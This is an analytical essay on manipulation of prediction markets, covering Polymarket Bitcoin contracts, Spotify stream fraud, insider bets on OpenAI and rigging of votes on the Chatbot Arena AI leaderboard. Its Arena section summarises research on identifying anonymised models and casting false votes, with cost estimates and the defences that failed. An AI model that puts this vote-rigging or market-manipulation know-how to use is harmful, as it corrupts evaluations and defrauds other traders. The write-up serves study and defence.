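The error in the price is therefore the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in its valuation. With 40% of the money and a valuation 10 points too high, the whale moves the price by 4 points. The formula suggests that 40% is not a general safety margin, because a whale that values the contract at nearly $1 when it is worth 50 cents would need only about 8% of the money to move the price as much. A manipulator who wants a high price for reasons outside the market might well trade this way.

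The market takes longer to recover when other traders are slow to revise their valuations. In simulations where the whale had 30% of the money, recovery was not much slower when traders gave small or moderate weight to the market price. When traders relied on the price alone, it swung back and forth and recovered more slowly.

These results probably differ from the $2 purchase, which still had an effect two months later, because every simulated trader gets new evidence about the truth in every round. Many Manifold traders probably had little to go on except the price, and may not have looked at the market again. AI contracts probably also vary in how much evidence traders have besides the price. Anyone can check a contract on the current leader of a public ranking against the ranking itself. The price of a contract on whether a company will release a model by a certain date may depend on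 rumour, and a trader who sees it rise has no easy way to tell whether the buyer is a manipulator or an employee.

A manipulator can also be hard to tell from a confident bettor. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader who bet about $45 million on Donald Trump in the 2024 US presidential election and temporarily raised Trump's price on Polymarket. Trump won, so the raised price was closer to the result. We can't tell from the size of the purchase whether the buyer wanted to influence opinion or just win the bet.

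### Which prices reach the news?

Most people who see a market price do not trade on it. News organisations increasingly report these prices. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, has an agreement with Polymarket, and CNN, CNBC and Fox have agreements with Kalshi.

In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured how often journalists quote a price after it has moved sharply. They extracted 1,582 sentences that quoted odds from 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets in 2024 and 2025. They could match 918 of the sentences to a particular contract, nearly always on Polymarket. They then found 44,976 jumps in Polymarket's trading records, defining a jump as a move of at least 5 points during a burst of buying or selling that was unusually one-sided for that contract.

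Journalists cited a contract's odds at a rate about 33% higher in the three days after a jump than in the same contract's ordinary weeks. The rate is the share of articles that cited the odds, among those in the collection that might have been referring to that contract, so heavy election coverage alone does not raise it.

The pattern held in both years for sport, politics, finance and cryptocurrency, but not for technology, the category closest to AI. After jumps, citations of technology contracts rose in 2024 but fell slightly in 2025. Only 0.68% of technology jumps led to a citation within a week, compared with 3.47% in politics. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that reporters cover product announcements directly and so have little reason to quote the odds. If they are right, a manipulator who wants headlines about an AI company would get fewer by trading contracts on that company than the overall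 figure of 33% implies.

The size of the jump also mattered less than the researchers had expected, and journalists mostly quote contracts that are already well known. The researchers measured a contract's prominence by how much money had previously traded in it. An increase of one standard deviation in prominence went with 84% higher odds of a citation, compared with 17% for the same increase in the size of the jump.

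Ibrahim and Zaki estimated what it would cost to move a price and have journalists cite the move. They calculated how much net buying or selling normally accompanied a 5-point change, then divided that amount by the share of jumps that journalists cited within a week.

| Contracts | Money accompanying a 5-point move | Jumps with a citation within a week | Money divided by citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
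| Least-traded fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| Most-traded fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |
| Politics | $15,766 | 3.47% | $455,000 |
| Technology | $8,228 | 0.68% | $1.20 million |
| Sport | $41,014 | 0.74% | $5.58 million |

The final figure stayed between about $0.7 million and $1.0 million across all five levels of prominence. Obscure contracts cost about one-eleventh as much to move as the most prominent ones, but journalists are almost 13 times less likely to quote them. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore found no group of contracts that was both cheap to move and widely cited.

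A manipulator would not have to pay the $1 million all at once. In the most prominent group, one attempt would take about $57,000 and have roughly a 7% chance of a citation, so getting one would take about 14 attempts on average. The money buys contracts that the manipulator can resell, perhaps at a loss, so the real cost could be far below the sum in the table. It could also be higher, because Ibrahim and Zaki had no historical record of the offers available to a buyer. They could measure an effect of trading on price for only 43% of the contract sides they examined.

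### Why the citations do not prove influence

The larger problem is that the citation rates cover all price jumps, including those caused by news. Suppose an AI company announces that it is delaying a model. Traders sell, the price drops by 20 points, and a reporter writing about the delay quotes the new odds. The announcement caused both the drop and the citation. A manipulator who produced the same drop without an announcement might get no coverage.

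To narrow down the explanations, Ibrahim and Zaki compared contracts that had jumped with others on the same topic in the same week that had not. Journalists still quoted the first group more often. They also removed citations from the day of the jump, since some of those articles might have come out before it, and the increase fell from 33% to 27%. Neither check rules out news that affects one contract in particular, as news of the delayed model would.

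Ibrahim and Zaki's method finds concentrated trading, which genuine news also causes. They did not try to identify manipulation. A price jump with no news behind it might fade before a journalist looked at it, or a journalist might investigate and find nothing. To separate these possibilities, Ibrahim and Zaki suggest changing the displayed probability while the news stays the same, or randomising what editors see. Either test would need the help of a trading platform or a newsroom.

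A quoted price has no effect on events if readers ignore it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers could consult a market before choosing a policy. The managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were present. Mere suspicion of manipulation had a similar effect, and led to worse choices even when nobody was manipulating the market. Manipulators may therefore cause people to ignore accurate prices, even if nobody believes the false prices they create.

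### The market on the AI extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, was preparing a one-sentence public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A Manifold user called Quinesweeper knew that such a statement was coming. On 20 May, ten days before it was published, Quinesweeper opened three markets on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

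Manifold Markets' *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* reports that the May market opened at 50% and that traders who had no evidence of a statement soon pushed it down to 10%. Purchases worth about $3 were then enough to make the price spike. Several people with inside knowledge bought yes-shares, and as the price rose, other users began to suspect a leak.

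CAIS privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. Quinesweeper sold the yes-shares, which lowered the price for a while. Quinesweeper also removed the market from public listings and asked Manifold whether it could delete the page. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information. CAIS never contacted Manifold directly, and Manifold's staff learned who had made the request only after the statement came out. By then, Quinesweeper had also hidden comments and changed username, and these attempts to hide the market had drawn more attention to it.

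This was mainly insider trading, since the people buying shares were not causing the statement. But they tried to control what others could learn from the price. According to one participant, a few of them agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply without arousing suspicion. Some also flooded the comments with jokes, and a number of users came to believe the price was high only because of the jokes. Manifold's top-ranked trader was 95% sure that somebody had inside information but thought the date was uncertain, bet against publication in May, and lost.

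Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, later explained that the organisation had needed time to prepare its press work and that the market had created an unnecessary risk of a leak. He argued that a more accurate forecast of whether a letter would appear was not worth a less effective letter. Manifold Markets accepted that an early leak could have weakened the statement, and apologised for any stress. It also pointed out that in other circumstances a very low price might have prompted somebody to start writing a statement, which would have helped to make the forecast wrong. That could not have happened here, because the statement was already under way when the market opened.

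The market led CAIS, an AI organisation, to try to have it removed, but CAIS was worried about the attention the market might attract, not about whether the price was 10% or 60%. Manifold Markets reports no change to the statement or its release, so the case is not evidence that a published probability changed a decision about AI. The price experiments and the citation study do not provide that evidence either, because Rasooly and Rozzi recorded only prices, and Ibrahim and Zaki did not follow readers after an article appeared. Deck and colleagues did show that a manipulated market led people to make worse choices, but in a laboratory task where they divided 100 units of experimental currency between "black" and "white".

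## Has anyone been shown to change an outcome to win a bet?

Someone has almost certainly changed an outcome to win a bet, though the strongest evidence doesn't identify who. It comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, where Dai and colleagues found a pattern of last-second trading that is hard to explain except as an attempt to win the bets. When investigators have named someone, they have usually found that the person misled other traders or used confidential information, and their published findings do not show that the person changed the event.

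### How a late Bitcoin trade can win the contract

Polymarket opens a new Bitcoin contract every five minutes, and the "up" side wins unless the price has fallen by the end. Until August 2026, Polymarket settled each contract using only two price readings, one at the start and one at the end. The readings came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

Suppose Bitcoin starts a round at $100,000 and stands at $99,980 with ten seconds left. A trader holds 9,000 "up" contracts, which will be worthless if the price stays there. If the trader buys enough Bitcoin to lift the price by $20, the contracts pay $9,000. If that Bitcoin cost $1.7 million and the trader then resells it at a price 0.01% lower, the trader loses $170 plus fees on the resale.

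A large purchase on Binance, the biggest exchange, can move Chainlink's price even though Chainlink combines prices from many exchanges. Other traders profit from price gaps between exchanges, and their trades keep the prices close together. Binance's price was typically within about 0.025% of Chainlink's.

The contract market is small compared with the Bitcoin market. In the median round, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts, each worth at most $1, while traders on Binance exchanged $3.15 million of Bitcoin. But a manipulator only has to move the Bitcoin price briefly at the end of a round. In half of all rounds, Bitcoin finished within 0.066% of where it began, so a small change in price could often decide the bet.

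### What changed when the contract launched

The contract began trading on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared the next eight weeks with a period in 2025 before Polymarket had any Bitcoin contracts of this type. For each ten-second interval, they measured net order flow on Binance, which is the difference between how much Bitcoin traders bought and how much they sold. A trade counted as a purchase if the buyer accepted a price already on offer, and as a sale if the seller did. A large net order flow means that buying far exceeded selling, or the reverse.

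After the launch, net order flow in the final ten seconds of a round, relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% higher than before. This late surge was about 3.9 times as large in rounds where the contract was still trading between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end as in other rounds. These close rounds, about 6% of the total, were the ones in which late orders were most likely to change the outcome.

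About a quarter of the late move reversed within ten seconds of settlement in the near-even rounds, and about a tenth did in the rest. There was no such reversal before the launch. The reversals suggest that some of the late trading was not a response to news. But most of the move lasted beyond those ten seconds, so some of the trading may well have been a response to news.

### Which rounds look manipulated?

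To find the rounds most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues divided each round's net order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second figure from earlier in the round. The median ratio was about 0.9. They labelled the 1,613 rounds in the top tenth, out of 16,073, as "manipulated". These rounds had ratios of at least 16.1.

The measure uses neither the contract's price nor its result, so the researchers did not select rounds for having suspicious outcomes. The selected rounds still fit the theory. About 19% were near even just before the close, compared with 4% of the others. The selected rounds were also more common at night and at weekends, when fewer people trade and a given purchase moves the price further.

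The label is still rough, because a top-tenth cutoff always marks a tenth of rounds as manipulated, even in a market with no manipulation.

The next test was whether the late trading decided the bets. The table shows how often the less favoured side won when a push supported it and in normal rounds. The last two columns cover a later period, after Polymarket started settling the contract on an average price.

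| Price of the favoured side | Underdog wins with a push, Feb–Apr | Underdog wins in normal rounds, Feb–Apr | With a push, after averaging | Normal rounds, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65.4% | 41.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70% | 68.3% | 29.1% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80% | 54.3% | 17.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90% | 54.4% | 8.7% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90–100% | 34.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

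Between February and April, 804 pushes went against the favoured side, and the underdog won about 410 of those rounds. At the normal rates it would have won about 130.

Late trading therefore seems to have changed the result of some 280 bets in eight weeks. The table doesn't show why people were trading. Heavy selling lowers the price whether sellers want to win a contract or are reacting to bad news. Dai and colleagues make this point about a similar comparison from after the switch to averaging. The timing, the reversals and what happened when the rules changed are stronger evidence that traders moved the price deliberately.

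### Who made the money?

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each of the 243,155 wallets (pseudonymous accounts) that traded the contract. They defined a manipulator as a wallet that had traded in at least five of the manipulated rounds and made at least $2,000 in them overall, and 821 wallets met that definition.

Those wallets gained $8.2 million in the manipulated rounds and only about $90,000 in all the other rounds combined. Professional market makers, who constantly offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million in the manipulated rounds. Retail traders, counted here as everyone else, lost the other $7.6 million. With stricter or looser definitions of a manipulator, the manipulators' gain ranged from $4.1 million to $10.0 million.

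These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because wallets picked for doing well in certain rounds will show a profit in those rounds even if they were only lucky, and may well show little or none elsewhere. The market makers' results are better evidence, because the study identified them mainly by how they traded. They earned an average of $215 in a normal round and lost $381 in a manipulated one.

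The study infers intent from profits, but those profits also don't show who pushed the price. The Binance records give the price, size and direction of each trade, but not who made it, so Dai and colleagues could not match a late Bitcoin purchase to a wallet that held the contract. Some of the 821 wallets may belong to people who never pushed the price, and one person may own several.

The $8.2 million also doesn't subtract Polymarket's fees or the cost of the Bitcoin trades. The wallets gained an average of $5,096 per manipulated round, and net order flow in the last ten seconds of those rounds averaged $1.7 million. Trading costs of 0.3% on that amount would have cancelled the gain. Large traders may well pay much less, but the true profit was probably well below $8.2 million.

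### Could it have been hedging?

Traders can have an innocent reason to trade Bitcoin and the contract together. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts will lose money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. Those purchases might accidentally push the price above the level at which those contracts pay out.

Dai and colleagues reject this explanation partly because of the rounds that late trading overturned. When one side is priced at 95%, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so a market maker has little risk to offset. Yet a third of the pushes against such heavy favourites succeeded.

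The timing also doesn't fit hedging. The market makers built up their positions steadily over the five minutes, so a careful hedger would have bought Bitcoin steadily too. In rounds with an upward push, net purchases on Binance were still close to zero after 215 seconds, and nearly all the buying came in the last ten seconds.

The sums involved make it implausible that market makers were waiting until the end to hedge. As a group, they were short about 1,350 contracts in a typical round with an upward push, so they could lose at most about $1,400. Hedging a loss that small wouldn't require buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin. This seems to me the most convincing of the arguments, because it doesn't depend on how sensitive the contract was at a particular moment.

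### A longer contract and an averaged price

If traders were pushing the price to win the contract, contracts whose outcomes are harder to influence should attract less late trading. Polymarket's contracts allow two tests of this.

The first is a fifteen-minute version of the same bet. In Dai and colleagues' model, pushing the price can change the result only if earlier trading has left Bitcoin close to its starting price. The more trading there is before the deadline, the less likely the price is to be that close. Suppose 40% of orders come from people who know which way the price should go, and the rest are random. The chance that buy and sell orders exactly cancel out is then 42% after two orders, 10% after ten and 3% after twenty.

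The fifteen-minute contract settles at every third five-minute mark, so the researchers could compare those marks with the others, before and after the contract launched. Late order flow rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the size of price moves and no reversal. Small potential winnings do not obviously explain this result, since the contract was the most heavily traded of Polymarket's up-or-down contracts at the time.

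The second test came in August 2026, when Polymarket changed the settlement rule for the five-minute contract. Bloomberg had reported the study's first version on 15 July, and Polymarket announced the change on 30 July. The contract settled on Bitcoin's average price over 30 seconds for a week, then over 60 seconds from 14 August. Under the 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price by a sixth as much as under the original rule.

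In the 79 days before the change, the late surge in near-even rounds was about 3.3 times as large as in other rounds. In the 79 days from 14 August, there was no detectable difference. Pushes also stopped deciding bets, as the table shows, but that would have happened whatever the traders' motives, because the same trade now had less effect. The disappearance of the extra trading is better evidence of motive, because people trading on news would have had no reason to stop. Hedgers might have traded less, since the last ten seconds now mattered less to them too, but the sums involved were already evidence against hedging.

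The manipulators' profits also almost disappeared. Dai and colleagues found 921 wallets that met their definition of a manipulator in the 79 days before the change. Those wallets made $7.4 million in manipulated rounds during that period and $8,000 in the 79 days afterwards, when only 323 of them were still trading the contract. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers had chosen the wallets for their past profits, which were partly due to luck.

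A further check suggests that luck accounted for only a small part of the $7.4 million. Manipulators might have adapted by spreading their purchases over the full 60 seconds, so the researchers looked at the 2,271 rounds with the most one-sided trading over that minute. They found little sign of manipulation there. When they applied the same profit rule to those rounds, they identified 184 wallets with gains of $1.1 million. Choosing winners after the fact can evidently produce a sizeable figure, but far less than $7.4 million, even allowing for the contract's lower trading volume by then.

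Many of the rounds originally labelled manipulated were probably ordinary. About 10% of rounds had a ratio of at least 16.1 before the switch, and 6% still did afterwards, when there was little to gain from a late push.

### Half a million false streams

A case from the music charts has clearer evidence that a measurement was false, but less evidence of who was responsible. On 29 June 2026, Malcolm Todd's song *Earrings* reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart after its streams rose by about 70% in a day. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it believed did not come from real listeners, and the song fell back to fourth, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity on prediction market* (2026).

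Kalshi's contract on the most-streamed song in the US in June drew about $3 million in trading. Kalshi paid out based on the inflated streaming figures before anyone confirmed that they were false. Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* reports that traders had put the Malcolm Todd song's chances below 3% before the surge, so a winning bet would have returned about 30 times its stake.

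If a bettor bought the streams, this was settlement manipulation, because the song had not become more popular. The bet is a plausible motive, but fake streams have other uses, such as collecting royalties or promoting an artist. Kalshi said it was investigating, and there was no suggestion that Todd or his team was involved. A Kalshi trader who studies streaming data reportedly raised the alarm after questioning how the song could have reached first place.

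### A politician who bet on himself

George Santos, a former US congressman, had complete control over the event he bet on: whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these markets, found that he had manipulated the contract's price. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the sequence:

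1. From 12 to 22 February, Santos bought "yes" contracts.
2. On 22 February, he asked on X what sort of suit he should wear to the address. The price rose, and he sold all his contracts at a profit.
3. On 23 February, he posted that his trip had become a nightmare, and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and it rose again.
4. About 40 minutes after the video, he began to buy "no" contracts.
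5. On the day of the address, he posted that he was watching from an airport. The "no" price rose, and he sold at a profit.

Santos made about $17,500 and agreed to give it up, pay an equal penalty and stop trading on regulated markets for three years. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement* (2026). Kalshi separately fined him $71,356 and banned him for life, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* (2026).

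The findings concern misleading statements and do not establish that Santos stayed away because of his bet. He could profit without staying away, by changing what other traders expected and closing his position before the contract settled, much as the blogger can sell once other traders expect a post. The case also differs from the usual picture of price manipulation because he moved the price mainly through his statements rather than his trades.

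### Bets that needed only advance knowledge

Several better-known cases involve the alleged use of inside information. US authorities accuse Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier, of using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They also accuse Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, of using internal search data to bet on the company's "Year in Search" rankings. As Akin Gump explains, both are insider-trading cases, so the authorities don't have to show that either bettor changed the outcome.

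Kalshi suspended Artem Kaptur, an editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast, after he traded about $4,000 on contracts related to MrBeast and had nearly perfect success with unlikely bets (GBH, 2026). Kalshi accused him of insider trading, not of altering a video to win. Someone who edits a video may know what is in it before the public does and may also be able to change it, so it would be hard to tell from the betting record alone whether an editor had used inside knowledge or altered the video.

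### What carries over to bets on AI

The Bitcoin contract was easy to exploit because a brief and fairly cheap action could change a single measurement at a known time. A contract that pays according to one reading of an AI leaderboard has the same features, and voting on the leaderboard costs even less than trading Bitcoin. The possible winnings can also be larger, since Polymarket's June contract on the best AI model had more trading than Kalshi's contract on the June song, and far more than a typical Bitcoin round.

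An AI contract that runs for weeks gives one company more time to pull clearly ahead, which should make a last-minute attempt to change the outcome less useful. The contract's length offers little protection if two companies are nearly tied on the last morning. Contracts on a company's decisions are more like the Santos case, because an executive may be able to decide the outcome alone or move the price with a hint.

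Manipulation would also be harder to detect in a monthly AI contract, which settles only 12 times a year. Dai and colleagues needed thousands of five-minute Bitcoin rounds, which run 288 times a day, to separate suspicious trading from ordinary trading. Price data on AI contracts would probably never reveal a pattern, so the evidence would have to come from the leaderboard's voting records, much as the evidence in the Spotify case came from its streams.

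## Can bets on AI releases and rankings be won by acting on them?

Anyone who can vote on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has some influence over contracts that settle on its ranking. One honest visitor has very little, but two research teams found in simulations that a determined voter could change the order of the models. Only a few people can influence the result of contracts on a company's decisions, such as when it will release a model. There is good reason to suspect that insiders have bet on such decisions, but the known cases do not show that any of them changed a decision to win a bet.

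### How votes decide the payout

Arena turns votes into scores by finding the set of scores that best fits all the votes together. If one model's score is *D* points above another's, voters should prefer its answers in a share

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of their comparisons. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text table with 1,539 points, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). Two other Google models followed, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. Carbon's 11-point lead over Argon means that voters would prefer it only about 51.6% of the time.

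Polymarket's monthly contract is about companies, so it pays out on Google whichever of the three Google models finishes first. A voter who wanted Google to lose would have to lift a rival above all three. Kalshi's monthly contracts each name one model, so a voter could make Carbon lose by closing the 11-point gap between it and Argon. That would be easier, but there is less money to be made from it, because trading in Kalshi's October contracts came to only about $97,000, compared with $4.2 million on Polymarket.

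Tie-break rules matter because a manipulator who only has to tie for first needs fewer votes. Kalshi uses a version of Arena's ranking in which one model ranks below another only if the gap between their scores exceeds the margin of error, so several models can share first place. Kalshi then breaks the tie by score, and a lead of a fraction of a point is enough. Polymarket also breaks ties by score, including unrounded values, and then by alphabetical order, according to the terms in Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?*.

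An older Polymarket contract, on whether Google would lead at the end of March 2025, ranked companies by score and broke ties alphabetically. Polymarket Explorer gives the example of Google winning a tie with xAI. The terms did not provide for comparing unrounded scores, so if the two companies had shown the same whole-number score, alphabetical order might have settled a market with $936,000 in trading.

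### How much is there to win?

The amounts traded vary widely. DeFi Rate recorded monthly trading in Polymarket's company contracts ranging from $2.9 million in September 2025 to $36.3 million in December 2025, with $22.3 million in June 2026. In contrast, 105 traders exchanged only about $8,000 in the contract on the best model on 20 June.

These totals overstate how much a trader could win, because a contract counts again each time it changes hands. By 15 June 2026, traders had exchanged $15.01 million in the end-of-June event, but open positions came to only $819,000, according to Polymarket data on the news site CryptoSlate. Nobody could have won more than that unless other people then placed new bets.

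Some of the trading volume also comes from bets on near-certain outcomes. According to Accrue, $7.5 million of the $29.0 million traded in Polymarket's January 2026 event was on whether Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, would have the best model, which it did not. Late in the March 2025 contract, one trader bought about 3,500 contracts on Google at 99.9 cents each. That added nearly $3,500 to the volume, but the trader could gain only $3.50.

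At one point in June 2026, trading in the end-of-month contract on Anthropic had reached $1.81 million. But the contract cost 88 cents, so someone who bought it and then voted for Anthropic's models could gain at most 12 cents per contract.

### How many votes would it take?

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this gives limited protection, because a program could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation using about 1.7 million past Arena votes, they found that roughly a thousand false votes could change the ranking.

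That figure leaves out most of the work, because the simulated attacker voted only when the chosen model appeared and had to go through many other comparisons first. The table shows the results for models near the top.

| Change in the simulated ranking | False votes | Comparisons needed to cast them |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| From 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
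| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |

Each useful vote took about 65 comparisons, because the simulated site chose its pairs almost evenly from a long list of models. The real site shows its best models more often, as Arena explained in a 2025 reply to critics of its testing rules. An attacker targeting first place would therefore need fewer comparisons for each useful vote than the table implies. The number of votes needed also depends on how close the leaders are, and the leaders in the simulation were models from 2024.

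Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking a site with no defences costs about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the model. At that cost, if a trader already holds contracts on a company and can raise its chance of leading by 50 percentage points, the attack would be profitable with as few as 900 contracts.

One of the defences they propose would make the attack much more expensive. If Arena ignored votes on questions that people had already used, the attacker would need to prepare separately for each comparison, at about $2.20 each. The 45,000 comparisons needed to move from second place to first would then cost about $99,000. To break even, the same trader would have to hold nearly 200,000 contracts, about a quarter of all those open in the June event on 15 June.

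Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, cut the required number of votes to hundreds. Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can slightly change the position of a third. An attacker can therefore use nearly every comparison instead of waiting for one model to appear. The improvement is larger than it sounds because Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, and by that count Huang's attack takes tens of thousands.

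However, reaching first place takes more than hundreds of votes. The models that Min and colleagues promoted mostly started in the middle or lower part of the table, and in one series of tests they started around 92nd. Models there are easier to move. In Huang's simulation, models at the bottom needed only about 30% as many votes as the leaders to climb a few places. Even with the more efficient method, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places on average.

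Their program also recognised models fairly well from answers to questions that were not in its training data. If that holds on the live site, the $2.20 estimate is too high, because an attacker would not have to start again for every question.

### Which defences held up?

When Huang and colleagues published their paper, Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for suspicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. These measures make each account or vote more expensive for an attacker. Huang and colleagues did not expect any of them to stop a rich attacker, who could hire many people to vote.

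They also tested a statistical check that compares a user's votes with the pattern among ordinary users. It caught careless attackers but missed those who made their votes look normal. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores made these attackers easier to catch, because their votes copied the errors, but large enough errors put the models in the wrong order. This would be an awkward remedy for a table that settles bets, because a contract might pay out on one of the errors.

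Min and colleagues tried three defences. Suspending users who kept giving the same verdict removed 80% of the benefit of one crude attack. A check like Huang's detected some attacks well, but much less well once the attacker added some honest-looking votes. The third defence threw out votes that went against the models' past records, regardless of who cast them. At its strictest setting, a model still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at the loosest.

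These results do not show what an attack would cost today. The two teams warned Arena in August and September 2024, and their data date from January 2025 or earlier. Castle, which sells bot protection, makes the same point about both studies and adds that a repeat attacker can spread the cost of preparation over several bets, which matters for contracts that recur every month.

In early 2025, Arena was not aware of anyone trying to manipulate the live ranking, according to a note in Huang's paper.

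### A trader who claimed to have done it

In 2025, an anonymous trader on Reddit claimed to have rigged votes on Arena and made $10,000 to $15,000 from bets on the ranking. The claim remains unverified. Arena disputed it, pointing to its defences and suggesting that the site may have filtered out the votes without the trader noticing. The post was then removed, and people in the discussion said Arena had requested this.

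Some readers reasonably found Arena's reply evasive, because it described the site's protections without stating that Arena had found and blocked these particular votes. But even if the trader did profit, that would not prove much, because a company can finish first without help. Checking the claim would require records from the trader's betting account, a list of which of these votes Arena had counted, and a recalculation of the scores without them.

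The $15,000 profit is believable, because it is about half of one per cent of the trading in the quietest month in DeFi Rate's records. But a believable amount is weaker evidence than there is in the Spotify case, where the company that ran the chart concluded that the streams were false.

### Bets on what OpenAI would do

Contracts on company decisions raise suspicions of insider trading. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee. Fidji Simo, the company's CEO of Applications, told staff in a message that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets" (quoted from WIRED in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI did not disclose the person's name or trades.

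WIRED also reported that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The signs included the account's age and trading history and the size of the bet. The events included the release dates of the video generator Sora and of GPT-5, and whether Sam Altman would return as chief executive after the board removed him in November 2023. Two days after his removal, someone bet from a new wallet that he would return, made more than $16,000, and never bet from that wallet again.

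In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. A handful of accounts also bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025, and it released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four of these accounts made over $13,000 in total.

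Some of these bets could have been made without an inside source. Newspapers were already reporting talks about Altman's return when the $16,000 bettor bought, so an outsider could have made the same guess. It would help to know how many new wallets placed large bets on OpenAI launches that did not happen, because if many did, some clusters of winners would be likely by chance. The browser bets are harder to explain by chance, because so many new accounts made the same bet in so short a time.

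But they are evidence that people knew about the launch, not that those people caused it. A company normally finishes a browser and chooses its release date more than 40 hours ahead. Someone who knows that date can collect the full profit without changing the schedule, and interfering would only add to the risk of discovery. Any one bettor had even less control over Altman's return, which depended on the board, the investors and a large part of the staff.

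### When does an insider become a cause?

The distinction no longer holds if the person who knows the date can also choose it, as when an executive brings a launch forward to win a bet. Nothing suggests that this happened with GPT-5.2.

The risk of this kind of interference is greatest when the planned release date is already close to the contract's deadline, much as late trades in the Bitcoin contract mattered most when the price was near its starting point. Moving a release from a Monday to the Friday before may cost the company almost nothing, but if the deadline falls on the Saturday, the earlier release turns a worthless contract into one that pays $1. No executive could do this with a model six months from completion.

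An insider can also acquire a motive to influence the outcome after placing the bet. Suppose a tester learns on Monday that a model will come out on Thursday, and buys contracts that pay out if it does. On Wednesday the tester finds a fault that would normally justify a delay. Reporting it would cost the tester money. If the tester keeps quiet to protect the bet, what began as ordinary insider trading has led the company to release a faulty model.

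Release decisions can also determine who wins ranking contracts. DeFi Rate reports that in July, September and October 2026, every model Kalshi had listed for the month lost because a model it hadn't listed ranked first. Someone who controls the release date of a strong new model could bet against the current leader, then win by releasing the new model the day before the ranking is checked.

Investigators could separate these cases by checking whether the employee bought before or after the company set the date. If the employee bought afterwards and nothing changed, they probably only used the information. If they bought first, the company has to ask who pressed for that date and why. Public trading records are not enough to establish the order, because they show when someone bought but not when the company set the date.

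In March 2026, Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people in a position to shape the outcome (Fortune, 2026). The third rule plainly covers an executive who sets release dates. It is less clear whether it also covers members of the public just because they can vote on Arena. Read literally, it might cover nearly everyone who trades the ranking contracts.

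### Would the money matter to people with shares?

Employees at AI companies often own shares, which give them a good reason not to sabotage a launch to win a bet, but little reason not to move its date slightly. The winnings should be compared with how much the action would lower the value of the employee's stock, not with the stock's total value. Suppose an employee with $2 million of stock could win $16,000. If sabotaging the launch would lower the share price by 1%, the employee would lose $20,000, which is more than the bet would bring in. If moving the launch by three days would lower the price by 0.01%, the employee would lose only $200.

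The threat of dismissal may be a stronger deterrent. Suppose an employee who gets caught would lose $500,000 in future pay and shares. With a 5% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $25,000, which makes the $16,000 bet a bad one. With a 1% chance, the expected loss is only $5,000. The OpenAI dismissal shows that a company can catch someone, and it may have made other employees think the risk is higher. It also shows that at least one employee of a leading AI company was willing to take that risk.

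The bets are too small to matter to the companies themselves. Winning every open position in the June event would have brought in less than $819,000, and these companies have billions of dollars in revenue. A high place on Arena is worth much more to them as advertising, and Min and colleagues call the promotional benefits substantial. Companies therefore had a reason to influence the ranking before anyone could bet on it. The trader on Reddit assumed that companies such as Google were also rigging votes, but a Google employee in the discussion flatly denied it.

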